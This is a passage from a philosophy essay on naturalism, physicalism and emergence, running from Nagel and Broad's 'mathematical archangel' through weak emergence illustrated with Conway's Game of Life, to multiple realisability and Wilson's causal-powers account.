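It does not fully answer the charge, because there is a kind of materialism between the two it distinguishes. Non-reductive physicalists also deny that "pain" means anything physical, and they also think that pains depend on organised bodies. They remain physicalists because they hold that a body organised like the cook's could not have existed without the pain. If pains never occur without suitable bodies, then such bodies are necessary for pain. Physicalists also need the right bodily state to be sufficient for pain, under any laws of nature. If Dewey, Hook and Nagel accepted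 that, Sheldon was right about them in the sense that matters now. If they thought that only a law of nature links the bodily state to the pain, they were closer to strong emergentism, and he was wrong. The distinction was not standard in 1945, so they can hardly be blamed for leaving the question open. Sheldon was not satisfied, and published a rejoinder under the same title in 1946.

Nagel came closer to an answer in "Naturalism Reconsidered", his 1954 presidential address to the Eastern Division of the American Philosophical Association. He thought that two theses were central to naturalism:

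- *Primacy.* Organised matter comes first in the causal order of nature. Whatever happens, including the appearance and disappearance of every quality, depends on how bodies in space and time are organised. There is no place for an immaterial spirit that directs events, or for a personality that survives the death of its body.
- *Variety.* The many kinds of things, qualities and functions that people find in the world are an irreducible feature of it. They are not a disguise for some more uniform reality underneath, and the connections between them are contingent and not logically necessary.

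Both a physicalist and a strong emergentist can accept primacy, but they may differ over variety. If the connection between the cook's firing and her hurt is contingent, there could have been firing without hurt, so physicalism is false and Nagel's naturalism would be non-physicalist. But Nagel contrasted contingent connections with logically necessary ones, and philosophers did not generally separate logical from metaphysical necessity until Kripke's work in the 1970s. A physicalist today could agree that the description of a zombie contains no logical contradiction and still hold that zombies are metaphysically impossible. The safest reading is that Nagel denied that anyone could deduce the hurt from the firing by logic alone, and had no settled view on whether the firing could have occurred without the hurt.

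His emphasis on variety also came from an older view. In 1935 he had written that he could not regard as honest a philosophy that concluded that the things of daily life were illusions. For a naturalist of this kind, the cook's pain is a fact that a theory has to accommodate.

### Physicalist and liberal naturalists

Arguments for physicalism became common from the 1950s onwards, many of them relying on causal closure, and "naturalism" increasingly meant physicalism rather than what the Columbia philosophers had meant by it. An essay published by the Independent Institute, an American think tank, laments the change. It describes the naturalism of Dewey, George Santayana and Hook as "generous", and says that it has largely given way to a narrower doctrine on which all distinctively human properties reduce to properties of the nervous system. That overstates the change, since non-reductive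 physicalists deny the reduction, but it is right about the general direction.

Papineau's own account, which is typical of physicalist naturalism, holds mainly that everything in space and time is identical with, or metaphysically constituted by, something physical. The main motive is causal closure, which makes it hard to see how the cook's pain could move her arm if the pain were separate from anything physical.

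In their 2004 collection *Naturalism in Question*, Mario De Caro and David Macarthur set out to recover a broader view, which they call liberal naturalism. They argue against what they call scientific naturalism, the view that the world contains only what successful sciences describe and that scientific inquiry is the only genuine source of knowledge. They reject gods and souls as firmly as any physicalist does. But they hold that persons, reasons, values and works of art are also part of nature, even if they appear in no scientific theory and nobody can reduce them to things that do. John McDowell, whom they count as an ally, argues that the ability to respond to reasons is natural because human beings acquire it through an ordinary upbringing, as a "second nature".

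Ram Neta objected in a 2007 review that there is no room for such a position. If reasons or values are neither things that scientists study nor fixed by such things, he doubted that anything distinguishes them from the supernatural. If they are fixed by such things, the liberal view becomes a form of the scientific one. De Caro and Alberto Voltolini answered in 2010 that a thing is supernatural when it conflicts with the laws of nature, not when the sciences leave it out. On this view, a person's reason for visiting a friend isn't supernatural, because it breaks no law of physics, even though physicists don't describe it.

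This answer gives liberal naturalists a position of their own, but it does little to explain the cook's pain. A liberal naturalist can call pain natural because it is an ordinary part of animal life. Nobody in the dispute doubts that pain is natural, except perhaps those who think a soul feels it. The unsolved problem is why the pain accompanies the neural firing, and whether the firing could have occurred without it. Saying only that the pain breaks no laws of nature answers neither question.

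Surveys suggest that philosophers do not consistently treat either naturalism or materialism as the broader label. David Bourget and David Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers to take the 2020 PhilPapers survey, and 1,785 did. About 50 per cent accepted or leaned towards naturalism, and 31 per cent non-naturalism. On the mind, about 52 per cent accepted or leaned towards physicalism, and 32 per cent non-physicalism. The 51 per cent for materialism about consciousness comes from a separate question in the same survey. In the 2009 survey, which 931 philosophers from 99 leading departments answered, about 50 per cent favoured naturalism and 26 per cent non-naturalism, while 56 per cent favoured physicalism about the mind and 27 per cent non-physicalism. The 2020 survey covered many more departments, so the smaller lead for physicalism does not by itself show that anyone changed their mind.

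Both surveys found slightly fewer naturalists than physicalists. If naturalism were simply the weaker view, there should be at least as many, because every physicalist would be a naturalist. One likely explanation is that the questions were about different things. The naturalism question was listed under metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is, and gave no definition. A respondent could think that minds are wholly physical but also that philosophers do not work like scientists, or that moral truths are not natural facts. Kitcher, in *Deweyan Naturalism*, thinks that all self-described naturalists probably agree on some minimal set of theses, but the surveys do not show what it is.

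### A ghost, a number and a life force

Three test cases show how far the versions of naturalism differ. The first is a ghost, a mind without a body, that moves the pans in the cook's kitchen. The second is the number seven, understood as an object outside space and time. The third is a life force that acts only in living tissue and obeys a strict law, but does not result from the forces that act elsewhere. The table shows which of the three someone holding each view could accept as existing.

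| View | Ghost | Number | Life force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicalist naturalism | No | Only as an exception | No |
| Nagel's two theses of 1954 | No | No | Yes |
| Scientific method alone | Yes, given evidence | Yes, if science needs it | Yes, given evidence |
| Liberal naturalism | No | Often yes | Yes |

Ghosts are a problem for anyone who defines naturalism by method alone. Nagel saw this in 1935. As Verhaegh reports, he imagined a heaven of disembodied spirits, some of whom might claim kinship with naturalism provided they kept submitting their principles to verification. Hook similarly held that naturalists do not rule out spirits in advance, but deny them for the same reason they deny fairies and leprechauns: nobody has found good evidence for them. This is an admirable attitude to evidence, but if careful investigators did confirm that a ghost existed, most people would say that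 naturalism had turned out to be false, while a purely methodological naturalist would have to say that it had been extended.

A liberal naturalist can exclude the ghost for breaking the laws of nature only if it does break them. But the ghost might move the pans according to regular laws of its own, which physicists could discover and add to the rest. Descartes's soul would be in the same position if it interacted with the brain according to fixed laws. Both are excluded by Nagel's primacy thesis, according to which every mind depends on an organised body. Anyone who wants naturalism to conflict with substance dualism needs something like that thesis, because an appeal to laws or to scientific method is not enough.

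Numbers create a conflict between the ontological and methodological sides of naturalism. An ontological naturalist has reason to reject numbers, because they have no place in the natural order and no effects. It is also hard to see how anyone could know about them, since people learn about the world through physical processes. Yet physicists use numbers in almost every theory. Hilary Putnam argued that the theories we have most reason to believe therefore commit us to mathematical objects, and a methodological naturalist ought to take that argument seriously.

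Hartry Field tried to escape the argument by showing that physicists could, in principle, state their theories without numbers, so that mathematics would be a useful fiction. Critics doubt that he could do this for every theory. Crispin Wright instead derives arithmetic from the principle that two collections have the same number when their members pair off one to one, which he regards as a definition of "number". The worry is that a definition should not be able to bring objects into existence. Nagel admitted in 1935 that a naturalist account of logic and mathematics was "still but a hope". By 1944 his solution was to treat the principles of logic as rules for using language, which describe no special objects.

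Physicalists usually avoid the problem by limiting their claim, as Papineau does, to things in space and time. This excludes numbers, which seems reasonable because numbers have no effects and nobody expects them to explain events. But the claim still covers the cook's pain, which begins when she touches the stove and ends some time later.

The life force is the closest of the three to the strong emergentist's view of pain, and scientists once took it seriously. Papineau traces its history. The mechanical philosophers of the seventeenth century thought that bodies act on each other only by impact, which ruled out a life force. Newton's followers posited vital and mental forces alongside magnetism and gravity, and their physics even allowed a mental force to arise spontaneously. That changed in the mid-nineteenth century, when physicists accepted the conservation of energy. A force that arose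 spontaneously might add energy to the world, so any vital or mental force now had to obey strict laws. Many people still believed in such forces. The phrase "nervous energy" survives from the idea that the mind stores potential energy and releases it as movement.

Papineau suggests counting this nineteenth-century view as a kind of ontological naturalism that falls short of physicalism. The forces were not physical, since they occurred only in living or thinking things and did not arise from anything more basic. But they obeyed laws, and scientists could study them like any others. Nagel's 1954 theses would also be compatible with them, because a force that appears only where matter forms living tissue depends on organised bodies and adds to the variety of the world.

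Belief in a life force declined because physiologists studied nerve cells in detail and found no effects that needed one. By the middle of the twentieth century, few scientists believed in it. So it is possible to be a naturalist without being a physicalist, but a naturalist who believes in such a force makes a claim that experiments can undermine. Someone who proposes a basic law connecting the firing of the cook's nerve cells with her pain is in a similar position, with one difference. Biologists had introduced the life force to explain how living things behave, so they could drop it once they had a better explanation. The cook can't drop her pain in the same way, because she didn't introduce it to explain anything.

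## The idea of emergence, from Mill to Broad

As belief in a life force faded, a group of mostly British philosophers and scientists looked for a way to treat life and mind as new things in nature without adding a force or a soul to explain them. They called their idea emergence.

Philosophers usually characterize emergence by dependence and autonomy. An emergent feature depends on a thing's parts and their arrangement. It is autonomous because it differs from the features of the parts and has laws or effects of its own. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a tornado depends on the dust and debris that compose it, yet a person can understand tornadoes well without knowing any particle physics. In the cook's case, dependence rules out a mind that could exist without her body, and autonomy rules out the view that her hurt is merely the motion of her particles. Dependence and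 autonomy each come in stronger and weaker versions, so philosophers now distinguish strong from weak emergence, but the early emergentists used one word for both kinds.

The main dispute was at first about life. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergence*, mechanists held that the parts of an organism and their relations fully explain its properties. Vitalists thought that a living body also contains something else, such as the directing principle that Driesch called an entelechy. The emergentists agreed that mechanism leaves something out, but they thought an organism consists entirely of ordinary matter. On their view, matter arranged in that way has properties that nobody could work out from the parts.

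### Forces that add and chemicals that do not

In *Of the Composition of Causes*, a chapter of his *System of Logic* (1843), Mill discussed how causes combine. If one force drives a body north and another drives it east, the body ends up exactly where it would have been had the forces acted one after the other. Each force has its full effect, so anyone who knows the separate effects can calculate the joint one. Mill called this principle the Composition of Causes, and thought it explained why mechanics is a deductive science.

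Chemistry seemed different to Mill, who thought that when substances combine, many of the laws they obeyed separately stop applying and new ones, which he called "heteropathic", take over. Water shows no trace of the properties of hydrogen or oxygen, and the taste of sugar of lead is not the sum of the tastes of acetic acid and lead. He thought organisms were a more extreme case, because adding up the actions of the ingredients would never give the action of a living body.

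The Stanford Encyclopedia describes heteropathic laws as adding to the basic physical laws without replacing them. That fits Mill's example of weight, since a compound always weighs as much as its elements. But Mill also wrote that new laws "may supersede one portion of the previous laws", and that the parts of an organism obey mechanical and chemical laws only as far as the laws of life do not counteract them. If he was right, a molecule in the cook's arm might not move as it would in a test tube, and causal closure would be false.

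Mill still hoped that chemistry would become deductive. He thought the properties of a compound would never be the sum of those of its elements, but that there might be a constant relation between the two, which would let chemists predict a new compound before making it. They already knew some relations of this kind, such as Dalton's law that elements combine in fixed proportions.

Mill was less hopeful about predicting the properties of the tongue than those of water. The tongue consists of gelatine, fibrin and similar substances, and he held that nobody could predict from their properties that it would taste anything, because a conclusion cannot contain a basic fact that the premises lack. His reason in the case of water was different: chemists had looked for a general law and not yet found one. Mill presented the two cases together, and Broad distinguished them eighty years later.

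The word "emergent" comes from the English critic and philosopher George Henry Lewes. In *Resultants and Emergents* (1875), he called an effect a resultant when it is the sum or difference of the forces that produce it, as a planet's orbit results from its forward motion and its motion towards the sun. The Information Philosopher quotes his definition of an emergent as an effect that several causes produce together but in a form that "does not display the agents in action". Lewes introduced this definition by saying that every effect is the product of its factors, although "we cannot always trace the steps". Taken literally, this makes emergence depend on what people can trace, so advances in chemistry might turn an emergent into a resultant.

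Lewes also discussed whether anyone could trace the steps from brain to feeling. In *Problems of Life and Mind*, he quoted an 1868 address by the physicist John Tyndall, who granted that every thought and sensation probably goes with a definite molecular condition of the brain. Tyndall said that an observer who knew these pairings could infer the feeling from the brain state, but only by learned association, since no reasoning leads from one to the other. By contrast, he expected physicists to eventually explain how an electric current deflects a magnetic needle. Lewes agreed that the change of a nervous process into a sensation is unthinkable, but he concluded that no such change occurs, because a single process is neural when viewed from outside and a feeling when viewed from within. His position on the cook's pain was therefore closer to the identity theory than to the emergentism that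 took its name from him.

### Alexander's piety and Morgan's pyramid

In *Space, Time, and Deity*, Alexander (1920) applied the idea of emergence to the whole of nature. He held that the basic stuff of the world is Space-Time and that everything else is a pattern of motions within it. On his account, matter appears when these motions reach a certain complexity, and colour, life and mind appear at later stages.

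Alexander thought that nothing explains why a given pattern brings a new quality with it. In *The Order of Empirical Qualities*, a chapter of the same book, he wrote that the investigator must accept emergent qualities with "natural piety", because their existence "admits no explanation". He rejected entelechies for the same reason. Driesch had pointed out that the cells of an early embryo can develop normally after an experimenter separates them, which no ordinary machine could match. Alexander replied that this shows what matter can do when it has the right plan, and that an entelechy adds nothing to the plan except a name.

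Yet he also held that the mental process and the neural process are one, and that each new level is expressible "without residue" in terms of the level below. He compared mental processes to a king, who is a man like his subjects but is not himself a subject. On this view, the cook's hurt is a process in her nerves with a quality that other neural processes lack, and no one could have predicted that quality from physiology, however complete.

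Interpreters disagree about what this amounts to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads Alexander as proposing levels of explanation rather than the more robust emergence of the others, while the Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that he was close to what philosophers now call weak emergence. His claim about prediction is harder to fit into that reading. If the physiological description leaves nothing out, it is puzzling that someone who had all of it would still not know that the process was conscious.

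C. Lloyd Morgan, the psychologist who had written about Sellars, had reached a similar idea by 1894. He first called it "selective synthesis", and explained in *Evolutionary Naturalism* that he had changed to Lewes's word because it was less ambiguous. In *Emergent Evolution* (1923), he illustrated the idea with carbon bisulphide, a compound of carbon and sulphur. Its weight is a resultant, which a chemist could have calculated before anyone had made the compound. Some of its other properties are emergents, which a chemist could learn only from the compound itself.

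Morgan drew nature as a pyramid. Atoms lie near the base, with molecules, crystals, plants and animals above them and human beings near the top. Two relations hold between the levels:

- Higher events *involve* lower ones. There is no mind without life, and no life without a physical basis.
- The course of lower events *depends* on the higher ones. When life or consciousness is present, physical events in the body run differently from how they would have run without it.

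The cook's pain involves the firing of her neurons, but what happens next in her arm depends partly on the pain. Morgan refused to call life or mind a force, because readers might imagine an agent pushing the molecules. He asked why anyone who believed in vitalism should not also believe in "crystalism" and "moleculism". He believed in God, but held that God is equally active in every natural thing and did not specially intervene when life or mind appeared.

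His argument that emergents are unpredictable is less convincing. He said that someone who had experienced only a lower level could not predict the next, because the relations that produce it do not exist yet. But engineers regularly predict the behaviour of machines that nobody has built. Something can be predictable even if it has never happened, provided that the laws covering it already operate elsewhere.

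### Broad's three theories

Broad, in *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925), dealt with this difficulty by making the laws the central issue. He asked why some things behave in ways that others do not, and compared three possible answers. In the case of living bodies, they are as follows:

- *Substantial vitalism.* Living bodies contain a special component, such as an entelechy, that lifeless things lack.
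- *Biological mechanism.* They contain no special component, and someone could in theory deduce their behaviour from their structure and from what their parts do in isolation or in lifeless things.
- *Emergent vitalism.* They contain no special component, and their structure and ingredients completely determine their behaviour, but nobody could deduce it from the parts, even in theory.

Broad thought substantial vitalism possible but unsatisfactory. Like substantial vitalists, chemists explain behaviour by components, and they sometimes named an element before anybody had isolated it. But they had isolated many other elements, and they can move a group of atoms from one compound to another and watch the properties change. Nobody can move an entelechy from a living man to a corpse and see the corpse revive.

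Broad's model of mechanism was a clock. Someone who has never seen a clock can predict what it will do from a description of its construction and laws about springs and rigid bodies learned elsewhere. He distinguished this from a stricter ideal, Pure Mechanism, on which there is one kind of particle, one basic law for how pairs of particles influence each other, and one rule for combining these influences. A biologist can be a mechanist about organisms without accepting Pure Mechanism.

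Even in mechanics, to predict what a whole will do, one needs to know both how its parts behave separately and the law by which their behaviour combines. Broad illustrated this with two taps. If each tap alone delivers a known amount of water per minute, it does not follow logically that both together will deliver the sum. They may share a pipe, so that each runs more slowly when the other is on, or one may be hot and the other cold, so that the volume changes when the water mixes. People expect the amounts to add up because they have seen similar cases.

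This is why Broad's definition of emergence mentions other wholes. Suppose that A, B and C stand in the relation R, making a whole R(A, B, C), and that every whole of this kind has a certain property. A, B and C can also occur in other arrangements. The property is emergent if nobody could deduce it, even in theory, from complete knowledge of A, B and C in isolation *or in wholes that do not have the form R(A, B, C)*. The clock's behaviour is not emergent, because a person can learn from other things all the laws needed to deduce it.

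Silver chloride seemed to pass this test. According to Broad, as far as chemists then knew, no general law connected the properties of every compound with those of its elements. Nor could they predict the properties of silver chloride by combining a law about all silver compounds with a law about all chlorine compounds. They had to study samples of silver chloride, and what they learned applied only to other samples of it. Silver and chlorine still determined the compound's properties, in that anything with that composition and structure had those properties and nothing else did. But Broad called the law connecting them "unique and ultimate".

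He called such laws trans-ordinal, because they connect one order of things with the order above. His example was a law that all bodies made of certain chemical substances in certain relations can reproduce. Intra-ordinal laws connect properties within a single order, as when a law links reproduction to other basic features of living things. Not every feature of a living body would need a trans-ordinal law. We might be able to deduce much of what the heart does from physics and chemistry, and the same laws govern a body's mass whether it is alive or dead.

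Broad saw nothing mysterious in a trans-ordinal law. Scientists could use it like any other law to make predictions and design experiments, but they could discover it only after observing an instance of it. Emergent vitalism differs from substance dualism mainly in that it adds a law rather than a thing, such as a soul.

On balance, Broad preferred emergent vitalism to mechanism about life. Organisms look as if someone had designed them, and the only machines whose origin we know had designers. Broad argued that a biologist who calls organisms machines should therefore accept a designer too, whereas an emergentist can suppose that matter has a natural tendency to form organisms. Mechanists have a better reply than Broad's argument allows, because natural selection can produce the appearance of design once there are things that reproduce with variation. Natural selection doesn't explain how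 the first reproducing things arose, but our ignorance of their origin is not evidence for a basic law by which matter forms organisms.

### The archangel and the smell of ammonia

Broad knew that people might mistake difficult calculations for emergence. To avoid this, he imagined replacing the physicist Ernest Rutherford with a "mathematical archangel", who can do any calculation and perceive the structure of atoms as easily as we see haystacks. If chemistry is emergent, even the archangel could not predict the properties of silver chloride without observing a sample.

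Broad then supposed the opposite, that chemistry is mechanistic, and asked what the archangel could deduce about ammonia. He would know that nitrogen and hydrogen combine when an electric discharge passes through a mixture of them, that the compound has three hydrogen atoms to one of nitrogen, and that it is a gas and dissolves readily in water. He could also predict the changes it would cause in the lining of a human nose and in the nerves behind it. But he would not know that these changes come with any smell at all, let alone the pungent smell of ammonia, unless someone told him or he had smelled it himself.

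Broad made a weaker claim about chemistry than about smell. He said that chemical properties were emergent "so far as we know", and admitted that chemists might find that all atoms consist of the same particles under the same laws. He was similarly cautious about breathing, which is a kind of movement. Since people can predict some complicated movements, he argued, nobody can prove that breathing is unpredictable. In such cases, apparent emergence may always reflect ignorance of the microscopic structure or an inability to do the mathematics.

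He made no such allowance for smells, colours and the other qualities we perceive by the senses. Laws connecting these with particles, which he called trans-physical, are "necessarily of the emergent type". He argued that a person can describe a motion nobody has ever seen by giving its direction and speed, but nobody could have formed the concept of sky-blue by thinking about colour in general, without seeing an instance. So even someone who knew that colours go with vibrations of some kind could not predict that a certain vibration would go with sky-blue.

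The argument may be too strong for individual shades and smells. Hume suggested that a person who had seen every shade of blue except one could imagine the missing shade from its neighbours. An archangel who had smelled many gases, and knew what each did to the nerves, might likewise work out the smell of ammonia. By Broad's own definition, that smell would then not be emergent, because the archangel would have learned the law from other cases. But an archangel who had never smelled anything would still have nothing to start from, and that is the case that matters for materialism.

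The example also covers the cook's pain, even though she feels it in her hand and nobody thinks it is in the stove. Broad did not assume that a smell is really in the gas. Even if the gas only *seems* to someone to smell, a law must still connect events in the nose and brain with that appearance. Similarly, the archangel could follow the heat into the cook's skin, the signals up to her brain and the movement of her arm away from the plate, and still not know that she was in pain.

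### Why the movement declined

Emergentism was at its height in the 1920s. Blitz reports that the International Congress of Philosophy and the Aristotelian Society in Britain both discussed it in 1926. By the mid-1930s it had almost disappeared as an active movement. Blitz knew of only one major book written against it, by the psychologist William McDougall in 1929, so it seems unlikely that philosophers' arguments alone ended the movement.

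Physicists did more damage to British emergentism. In 1927 Walter Heitler and Fritz London used quantum mechanics to explain why two hydrogen atoms form a molecule, and others extended the approach to more complicated bonds. The Stanford Encyclopedia attributes the movement's decline mainly to advances like these in quantum chemistry and molecular biochemistry, and cites a 1992 study by Brian McLaughlin, who also gave the "British emergentists" their name. The biology probably confirmed the decline more than it caused it, because Watson and Crick described the structure of DNA only in 1953, when the movement had been out of fashion for almost twenty years.

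The chemical discoveries count against the silver chloride example. An archangel could learn quantum mechanics from hydrogen and helium, apply the same equations to silver and chlorine, and deduce how the two combine without ever seeing the compound. Chemists cannot solve those equations exactly for most molecules, but Broad considered mathematical difficulty trivial for this purpose. Some philosophers have recently reopened the question of how chemistry relates to physics, though few defend Broad's view of compounds. Biologists also undermined reproduction, his example of a basic feature of life, when they described how cells copy DNA and use it to build proteins. Alexander and Broad both accepted that successfully explaining a property would show it was not emergent, so these examples fail by their own standard.

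None of this affects Broad's argument about the smell of ammonia. Broad had assumed a mechanistic chemistry when he described what the archangel could deduce, and quantum mechanics later confirmed much of that assumption. Biologists can now explain far more about the nose and the nerves, but Broad had already granted the archangel all of that knowledge.

Critics of emergentism can still argue that people were wrong to think chemical bonds and reproduction were beyond explanation, so they are probably wrong about smell too. But bonds and reproduction are matters of how things move, combine and divide, and Broad had always allowed that such behaviour might be deducible. His reason for treating smell as a separate case did not depend on the state of chemistry. The explanation of bonds and reproduction does weaken the emergentist's position, though. Broad could present the law connecting nerves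 with smells as one of many trans-ordinal laws throughout nature. Without the chemical and biological examples, it looks much more like one of Feigl's nomological danglers, an exception attached to an otherwise unified science.

Broad did not establish that the smell needs a basic law at all. He concluded from the archangel's failure to deduce the smell that physical facts alone do not fix it. That follows only if a perfect reasoner could deduce everything that the physical facts fix. Lewes would have denied this, since he thought that one process can be known in two ways and that knowing it in one way does not give knowledge of it in the other. Many physicalists make a similar reply to Frank Jackson's later story of Mary, a scientist who knows all the physical facts about colour but has never seen any. They can agree that the archangel would learn something by sniffing the bottle, and still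 deny that ammonia's smell requires an additional law.

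## Weak emergence: new patterns fixed by physical facts

Broad would not have called a pattern emergent if his archangel could have calculated it from known laws, however long the calculation. Scientists now commonly use the word for such patterns. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on emergent properties, interest in emergence revived in the 1970s, when researchers discovered and built complex systems whose parts interact in ways that do not simply add up. The philosophical idea that suits these systems is weak emergence, in which the underlying physical facts fully fix a pattern that is new at the higher level.

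Physicalists can accept weak emergence because it requires no basic laws beyond those of physics. But it is hard to explain what "new" means. If a pattern were new whenever no part of the system has it, far too much would be emergent. As Kistler points out in *The Material Mind*, weighing 70 kilos would be an emergent property of a person, because no part of her weighs that much.

### Surprise and simulation

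Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a high-level phenomenon weakly emergent when truths about it are unexpected given the principles governing the lower level. He calls it strongly emergent when nobody could deduce those truths from the lower level even in principle. Chalmers accepts that what surprises one person may be obvious to another. In notes from 1990 attached to the paper, he wrote that emergence is a psychological property that depends partly on an observer's interests and on how hard she finds the deduction.

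In the same notes, Chalmers tried to narrow down which surprises count as emergence. A long program in COBOL, an old business programming language, does things that nobody could easily foresee from the computer's circuits, but the programmers created that complexity themselves by the way they organised the circuits. Chalmers thought "emergence" fitted better where simple parts, combined in simple ways, produce something complex and interesting, so that people seem to get something for nothing.

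Mark Bedau's *Weak Emergence* (1997) considers a system of small parts and a rule for how the states of those parts change over time. A large-scale state of the system is weakly emergent if someone can derive it from the rule and the external conditions, such as the starting state, "but only by simulation". To simulate the system is to apply the rule to every part, apply it again to the result, and repeat until the time in question. The position of a planet orbiting a lone star is not weakly emergent, because an astronomer can calculate where the planet will be in a thousand years without working through the years in between. Weak emergence depends on whether such a shortcut exists, not on whether anyone has found one or is surprised by the result. Where there is no shortcut, even a perfect calculator like Broad's archangel would have to go through every step, though she would do it much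 faster than we could.

### The glider and the R-pentomino

Both philosophers illustrate their definitions with the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised and Martin Gardner introduced to the public in a 1970 magazine column. Gardner's readers could play it with flat counters on a large checkerboard. Each square, or cell, is either alive or dead and has eight neighbours, counting the diagonal ones. Time goes in steps, and two rules fix what happens at each step:

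- A living cell stays alive if two or three of its neighbours are alive. Otherwise it dies.
- A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive. Otherwise it stays dead.

The player chooses which cells are alive at the start and then only applies the rules. Here is what happens to one pattern of five living cells, the glider, with # for a living cell:

```
step 0     step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4
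. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

In the first step, two of the living cells die because each has only one living neighbour, and two dead cells with three living neighbours come alive. After four steps the original shape reappears one cell lower and one cell to the right. The glider has moved, although the cells stay in place and only switch on and off.

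It also obeys a law of its own. Let F be the operation of applying the rules once to the whole grid, T the operation of shifting everything one cell down and one cell right, and g a grid that contains only this glider. The diagram shows that

F⁴(g) = T(g)

The rules are the same everywhere on the grid, so it makes no difference whether a player shifts the pattern first and then applies them, or the other way round. It follows that, for any whole number k,

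F⁴ᵏ(g) = Tᵏ(g)

If the glider hits nothing, it will move 100 cells diagonally in 400 steps, and we can predict this without simulating each step.

Chalmers uses gliders as his example of weak emergence. People who know only the two rules would not expect gliders, yet the rules and the starting pattern determine everything a glider does. Even Conway and his colleagues discovered the glider only when Richard Guy noticed one among the debris of another pattern. On Bedau's definition, however, the glider's motion is not weakly emergent, because the second equation gives a shortcut for predicting it.

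The pattern that produced Guy's glider was the R-pentomino, which also has five living cells:

```
. # #
# # .
. # .
```

Every other connected shape of fewer than six cells settles down within 10 steps, according to the *R-pentomino* article in LifeWiki, an online encyclopedia of the game. The R-pentomino spreads irregularly, throws off gliders, and repeatedly makes and destroys small stable objects. It settles at step 1103 with 116 living cells, which form eight square blocks, six gliders heading outwards, four "beehives", four "blinkers" and three other small objects. After that, prediction is easy again, because each remaining object stands still, alternates between two arrangements, or glides away.

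No one knows how to get the number 1103 from the rules except by running the R-pentomino. The pattern's fate is therefore unexpected, as Chalmers requires, and as far as anyone knows it can be derived only by simulation, as Bedau requires. Bedau admits he has no proof that simulation is the only way. Mathematicians have proved that no single procedure can tell, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle. This is because Conway showed that streams of gliders can act as the signals of a universal computer, and no procedure can tell, for every computer program, whether it will ever stop. But this result does not rule out a short cut for the R-pentomino in particular. Bedau regards the fact that nobody has found one as good empirical evidence that none exists.

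Critics have faulted his definition for including too much and for including too little. For example, it would count a random mess of cells as weakly emergent if only a simulation could reveal it. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* therefore also requires the large-scale states to be compressible, meaning that they have a description shorter than a full list of the details. This idea comes from Daniel Dennett's work on patterns in the Game of Life. "A glider here, heading down and to the right" is a compressed description of a patch of cells, but a random patch has no such shorter description.

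Thorén and Gerlee, in *Weak Emergence and Complexity*, worry about the opposite problem. If a large-scale pattern follows regularities, those regularities look like the short cuts that Bedau excludes, so his concept might apply only to chaotic systems. Bedau has an answer in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*. In one version of the game, a living cell needs exactly three living neighbours to survive, and every pattern he tried quickly shrinks to a few small stable objects. Players learn this by watching many runs, much as people learn that rocks break windows, rather than by deriving it from the rules. The answer works, but if a mathematician found a quick way to derive the final state of every such pattern from the rules, those states would turn out never to have been weakly emergent.

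Bedau's definition seems to measure how hard a derivation is more than how new the pattern is. It leaves out the glider's motion, which many people would give as their first example of emergence. *Setting the Demons Loose* argues more broadly that the lack of a computational short cut does not guarantee unpredictability or emergence. More importantly for the cook, the difficulty of predicting her pain would not settle how it is related to the firing in her brain. Even if nobody could predict her pain without simulating every neuron, the pain might be the firing, something the firing realises, or something joined to it by an extra law.

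### Multiple realisability

Many philosophers of mind therefore define weak emergence by how a higher-level state relates to the lower-level state beneath it, not by how anyone could find out about either. Most start from multiple realisability, the idea that many different physical states can realise the same higher-level state.

Hilary Putnam argued in 1967 that different physical states can realize the same mental state, using a comparison between minds and computer programs. Even two people with exactly the same type of headache could differ in the details of their neural states.

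Jerry Fodor extended the argument in 1974 to what he called the special sciences, meaning those other than basic physics. For example, people have paid for things with strings of wampum, with banknotes and by signing cheques. These have nothing interesting in common physically, but an economist's law about payments covers them all. Fodor concluded that payment is not a type of event that physicists recognise, even though every payment is a physical event.

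The glider is a small example of the same thing. Sixteen arrangements of five cells count as gliders, four for each diagonal direction. Being a glider can't be the same as having any one of these arrangements, because a glider changes arrangement at every step and is still a glider.

Multiple realisability supports the claim that higher-level types are distinct from physical types, but it does not show that they are nothing beyond the physical. A dualist could agree that many kinds of brain produce thirst and add that each does so through a special law. A physicalist needs a relation by which the physical state guarantees the higher-level one without such a law, and philosophers have proposed several.

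### Distinct but nothing extra

Putnam's comparison suggests that a mental state is defined by its causal role. Suppose that being thirsty is being in any state that lack of water causes and that makes a person want a drink and reach for one. If a certain pattern of firing plays this role in the cook, then she is thirsty whenever that pattern occurs, without any further law connecting the two. Thirst is still not the same type of state as her firing pattern, because a different pattern could play the role in somebody else. Under different laws of nature, the same firing might not move her arm, and so might not play the role. Physicalists therefore have to include the laws of physics among the facts that guarantee her thirst.

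Other philosophers, including Cynthia and Graham Macdonald and Stephen Yablo, compare mental and physical states to red and scarlet. Painting a wall scarlet is enough to make it red, but being red is not the same as being scarlet, because a crimson wall is red too. Philosophers call red a determinable and scarlet one of its determinates, or specific ways of being red. On this view, the firing of the cook's neurons is a specific way of being thirsty. The comparison gives physicalists the necessity they want, because a scarlet wall would be red under any possible laws of nature.

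It is less clear that thirst fits the model. Scarlet and crimson differ in colour, the same respect in which both are red. But two firing patterns that realise thirst might differ in chemistry or wiring, and it would be odd to describe that as a difference in how someone is thirsty.

Sydney Shoemaker and Jessica Wilson rely on causal powers instead. A feature's powers are what it contributes to the effects its owner can have. A magnet attracts pins because it is magnetic and falls when somebody drops it because it has mass, so these two features have different powers. According to Wilson (2024), in *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence*, a feature S is weakly emergent from a physical feature P on a given occasion when two conditions hold:

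1. S depends on P at that time, in something made of nothing but physical matter.
2. S has some of the powers of P but not all of them, or in symbols, ∅ ≠ powers(S) ⊊ powers(P).

The second condition is surprising, because people tend to expect something emergent to have more powers than its base. Wilson's own example is thirst. Suppose that the cook is thirsty after an hour at the stove, that a pattern of firing P realises her thirst, and that a different pattern Q would have realised it in her sister. A simplified list of their powers might be:

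- powers(P) = {make her reach for a glass, make her ask for water, cause reading 1 on an electrode, use oxygen at rate 1}
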